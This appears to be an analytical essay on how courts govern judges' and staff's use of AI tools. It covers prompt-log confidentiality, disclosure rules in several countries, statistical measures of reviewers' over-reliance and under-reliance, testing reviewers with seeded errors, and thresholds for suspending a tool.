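Judges deliberate in private so that they can try out an idea and drop it. A log of their prompts could reveal more than a notebook. Suppose the judge in the late-claim case asks the tool at 9:00 for the strongest ruling for the company, and at 9:20 for the strongest one for the borrower. If the borrower's lawyer obtained the log, the 9:00 request might look like proof that the judge had already sided with the company, even though it was part of a careful review. A judge who fears this may stop asking for contrary drafts, or ask for them on a private account that leaves no record with the court.

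The DC Courts warn judges and their staff not to give AI tools information that could disclose internal deliberations, especially tools that may not keep it confidential. The policy exempts tools the courts have contracted for or developed. This protects deliberations from outsiders but doesn't settle who inside the court system may read the log.

When a judge in Brazil uses generative AI for a decision, the court must record that use, but the systems it buys must also offer the option of deleting the prompts or never storing them. An auditor may therefore learn that AI helped with a ruling but have no way to find out whether the judge asked it to draft one sentence of the ruling or to decide the outcome.

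One solution is to keep two records. The first would list the tool, version, task, reviewer and time, and the court's auditors could see it. The second would hold the prompts, outputs and drafts under seal, and a different judge could open it only if a party gave a specific reason for doubt, such as a fake case cited in the ruling. None of these policies sets out such a system, but it would have helped in Mississippi, where the appeal judges had only Judge Wingate's assurance that the invented citations hadn't affected his decision.

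The sealed record would have to last until any appeal is over. The EU's six-month minimum for logs would have been too short in Wingate's case, because the last fake citation came to light more than a year after the order. A free chatbot is unlikely to support any of this. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) advises judges to use enterprise-grade tools with strong privacy and audit controls.

### Telling the parties

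Colombia has one of the strictest disclosure rules. In *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), its Higher Council of the Judiciary requires judges and staff to state clearly how and to what extent they used AI, and where the results appear in the proceedings or the decision. They also may not present AI text as their own. The purpose is to let the parties contest what the AI produced.

In Brazil, courts must tell the public in general terms that they use AI, but the judge who signs a decision chooses whether to mention it in that decision. Judges in England generally don't have to disclose their use of AI either, though the tax judge in *VP Evans v HMRC* did.

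California's court rule sets a higher threshold for disclosing AI use than the model policy that preceded it. The February 2025 model policy called for a label on written or visual work for the public if AI had generated "a substantial portion" of it, according to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025). Rule 10.430 requires disclosure only if the work consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one paragraph of a ten-page notice can leave the label off. The rule also requires courts to adopt AI policies, but these don't have to cover judges in their adjudicative role, according to State Rules' *Administration of the Judicial Branch*. A court can therefore leave a judge who drafts a judgment with AI out of its policy, even though the policy must cover a clerk who does the same.

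The best argument for disclosure is that the parties are good at finding errors. They know the file, and the losing side has a strong reason to search it. Without disclosure, they may never suspect that the judge missed their main exhibit because an AI summary left it out. Colombia's Constitutional Court could review the Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT only because he had disclosed it in his ruling.

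However, a label can be alarming and uninformative. "The court used AI in preparing this judgment" could mean that software corrected the spelling or that it decided the case. The label invites an appeal either way, but the parties still don't know what to look for. A Thomson Reuters article argues that compulsory disclosure in lawyers' filings doesn't necessarily make the filings more reliable and can give false assurance. The same could happen with judgments if readers assume that a judge who discloses using AI must have checked its output. Judges who expect the label to cause trouble also have a reason to hide their use of AI.

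These objections apply mostly to vague labels. A judge could instead write, "An AI tool summarised exhibits 1 to 40. I read exhibits 3, 7 and 12 in full." The losing party then knows to look at the other 37. Better still, the judge could show the parties the summary before the decision, as the AAA does in its AI arbitrations, so that they could correct it without an appeal. Judges need not disclose that they used AI to correct spelling, and requiring them to do so would make the important notices easier to miss.

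### Why the override rate misleads

A court that keeps good logs can easily count how often its reviewers override the AI, and may be tempted to treat the result as a measure of vigilance. Suppose a reviewer overrides 5 of every 100 findings. If the tool is 95% accurate, it makes five errors in 100, and the reviewer may have caught every one. If the tool is 80% accurate, it makes 20 errors, so the reviewer has let through at least 15. In general:

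*errors let through* ≥ *AI errors* − *overrides*

This is the best case, in which every override was right. If the reviewer with the 95% accurate tool instead overrode five correct findings, ten results in 100 would be wrong, twice as many as with the tool alone.

Setting a target override rate would make things worse. If a court told its staff to override at least 10% of findings, those using the 95% accurate tool would have to reject some correct findings to comply.

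### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Two rates describe the review properly, and both require someone to know which AI findings were right:

*over-reliance rate* = *wrong findings accepted* ÷ *all wrong findings*

*under-reliance rate* = *right findings rejected* ÷ *all right findings*

Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no findings in debt cases, such as whether a company sued in time, and gets 940 of them right. Reviewers catch 36 of the 60 errors and wrongly reject 19 correct findings.

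| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finding is right | 921 | 19 | 940 |
| AI finding is wrong | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

The over-reliance rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%, and the under-reliance rate is 19 out of 940, or 2%. The final decisions contain 24 + 19 = 43 errors. A reader could not tell from the override rate of 5.5% that reviewers missed two in every five of the AI's errors.

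If reviewers without the tool were 86% accurate on the same findings, they would make 140 errors. The court would therefore make 97 fewer errors with the tool, even though its reviewers over-rely on it badly. Both the 40% that a critic might quote and the 97 that a vendor might quote can be accurate.

The gain isn't shared evenly. If unaided reviewers would also have been 86% accurate on the 24 findings that slipped through, they would have got about 21 right, and the tool would have left those 21 people worse off. The true number is probably lower, because findings the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. Worledge and colleagues counted such cases directly in the Los Angeles trial.

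The table also shows that review reduces the number of errors from the 60 the tool would make alone to 43. If the reviewers had rejected 40 correct findings instead of 19, the total would have been 64, and the court would have made fewer errors without review. That would be a reason to retrain the reviewers rather than end the review, since the law and the parties still require a person to decide.

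### Where the right answers come from

To fill in such a table from real work, a court would have to have other people decide a random sample of findings again without seeing the AI's answer. This is slow because, with a tool that is wrong 6% of the time, they would have to redo about 330 findings to find 20 errors.

Reviewers would also disagree with each other. In the Los Angeles audit, pairs of law students gave the same answer on the balance of the debt in 92% of cases. But nearly all the files were in order, so two people who approved almost everything would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.50. This is why Worledge and colleagues used the majority answer from three students. They also tested the tool on 168 cases that they had not used to develop it. A court should require the same of any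 vendor, because a tool usually does better on files that its makers have already tuned it for.

Random samples may contain none of the errors that matter most. The students in the trial were 97% to 99% accurate on the sworn declaration, but no case had a defective one, so the trial didn't test whether they would notice a missing declaration.

Seeding errors solves both problems. The tester removes the declaration from a file or changes a date in an AI summary, so they know the right answer without a vote.

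### How many seeded errors are enough

Catching every seeded error proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer misses a proportion *m* of errors, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *m*:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a reviewer who catches 20 errors out of 20, this gives 13.9%. Someone who misses one error in seven on average would still catch all 20 about one time in 20.

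| Seeded errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A court that wants to show that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors therefore needs them to catch 59 out of 59 seeded errors. If they miss one, the court needs 93 seeded errors to support the same claim. Catching 18 out of 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 28%.

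The test must also contain many correct findings, both to measure under-reliance and because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If one finding in 20 is wrong, which is close to the rate in the example, 59 seeded errors require 1,180 findings. Students with the tool in Los Angeles took 37 seconds per requirement. At that pace, the test would take about 12 hours, or an hour each for 12 reviewers. Splitting it would measure the group's performance, however, and might not reveal one careless reviewer.

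### Keeping seeded errors out of live cases

Courts shouldn't test reviewers by planting errors in live cases, the way airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and notifies the screener straight afterwards. If a reviewer misses a planted false date, someone may lose their case because of a test. The tester could plan to remove the error before the judge signs, but in New Jersey and Mississippi drafts reached the docket before anyone had reviewed them, and a draft with a planted error could too.

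Testers should therefore use only closed or invented cases, mark every altered file, and store it outside the court's case system. Closed files still contain real people's details, so testers should leave out any sealed material.

The drawback is that reviewers search harder than usual when they know they are being tested. If staff agree, a court can reduce this effect by mixing a few closed files into their work over the coming year without telling them when. The software would have to prevent anyone from issuing an order in those files.

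People will also resist tests that could damage their careers, and judges can reasonably object to administrators grading them. Brazil's resolution describes the national committee's monitoring of AI use as non-disciplinary, although the committee may pass its findings to a body that can act on them. If courts published only their overall results and gave individual results only to the person tested, the public would still learn whether review works.

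### Testing by type of error and by party

An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness, because reviewers might catch every fake case but hardly any omitted arguments. A court should therefore report separate results for false citations, misstated facts, omissions and faulty reasoning, which requires a larger test. If the court divides 59 seeded errors among five types, each type gets about 12, and reviewers who catch all 12 could still have a miss rate of up to 22% for that type.

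The court should also check whom the missed errors hurt. Suppose reviewers catch 27 of 30 errors that harm debt buyers but only 18 of 30 that harm borrowers. They catch 75% of the errors overall, but miss 10% of those that harm debt buyers and 40% of those that harm borrowers. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It could easily develop where debt buyers have lawyers who complain about mistakes and most borrowers never respond, because staff would hear mainly about the errors that harm debt buyers.

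Worledge and colleagues ran a related test on the Default Assistant. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest different races and genders, and ran each case eight times. The tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. They tested the tool without human reviewers, so the result doesn't show whether the defendant's name affects how readily a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation. A court could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same file with the same seeded error, changing only the defendant's name.

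### What courts have published

The Superior Court of Quebec reported in April 2026 on a pilot in which 22 judges used Microsoft AI tools for four months, mostly to revise and translate text. The court said the project might be one of the first documented and controlled experiments of its kind in a Canadian superior court. According to Mach, the judges recorded fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions, and 84% of those who responded said the tools were useful and did not compromise their autonomy or judgment.

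Both figures are encouraging, but neither measures over-reliance. The count includes only hallucinations that somebody noticed, so it would be the same if the judges had missed nine more. Judges don't know which errors they believed, so their confidence in their own judgment is also weak evidence. The court could have estimated how many hallucinations the judges missed by planting 20 errors in practice texts and counting how many the same judges found.

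The Los Angeles trial comes closer to a proper test, but it tested law students and not the court's own staff.

### What result should suspend a tool

Official rules provide for suspending a tool but don't set a numerical threshold. In Brazil, the national committee sets a deadline for fixing a non-compliant tool based on how serious the problem is. If a tool is too opaque and nobody can correct it, the court may have to withdraw it. Courts there must also report adverse incidents to the committee within 72 hours. Colombia's judges must stop using a tool that turns out to threaten human rights.

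The case for suspending a tool is clearest when reviewers end up with more errors using it than they make without it. In the example, there were 43 errors with the tool and 140 without it, which is a good reason to keep it despite the 40% over-reliance rate. But if 20 of the 24 accepted errors were omitted arguments, the court could stop using the tool to summarise arguments and keep it for finding dates.

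Some errors, such as a missed deadline that makes someone lose their case, are serious enough to need their own limit. Suppose the court suspends the tool for that task whenever reviewers miss three or more of 20 seeded errors. Reviewers who miss 5% of errors on average would fail by chance about one time in 13. Those who miss 30% would nearly always fail, but those who miss 15% would pass 40% of the time. Because a test this small can't reliably identify mediocre review, only very poor review, the court should repeat it and combine the results. The court should also restart the testing after a major update to the tool, because Quebec's Superior Court found that keeping up with changes in its tools' behaviour was itself a problem.

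A court can sometimes decide without statistics whether to allow AI software, by having judges try it. Several judges at the Quebec Court of Appeal tested AI legal software over several weeks. Mach reports that the trial raised so many concerns that the court barred judges, clerks and other staff from using the software for now.

Suspending a tool does not help people whose cases it already affected. Suppose a court used the tool in 3,000 rulings on filing deadlines, the tool made an error in 2% of them, and reviewers missed 40% of those errors. About 24 people would then have a wrong ruling, and most of them wouldn't know it. If the court recorded the tool, version and task each time, it can find those 3,000 files and recheck the dates.
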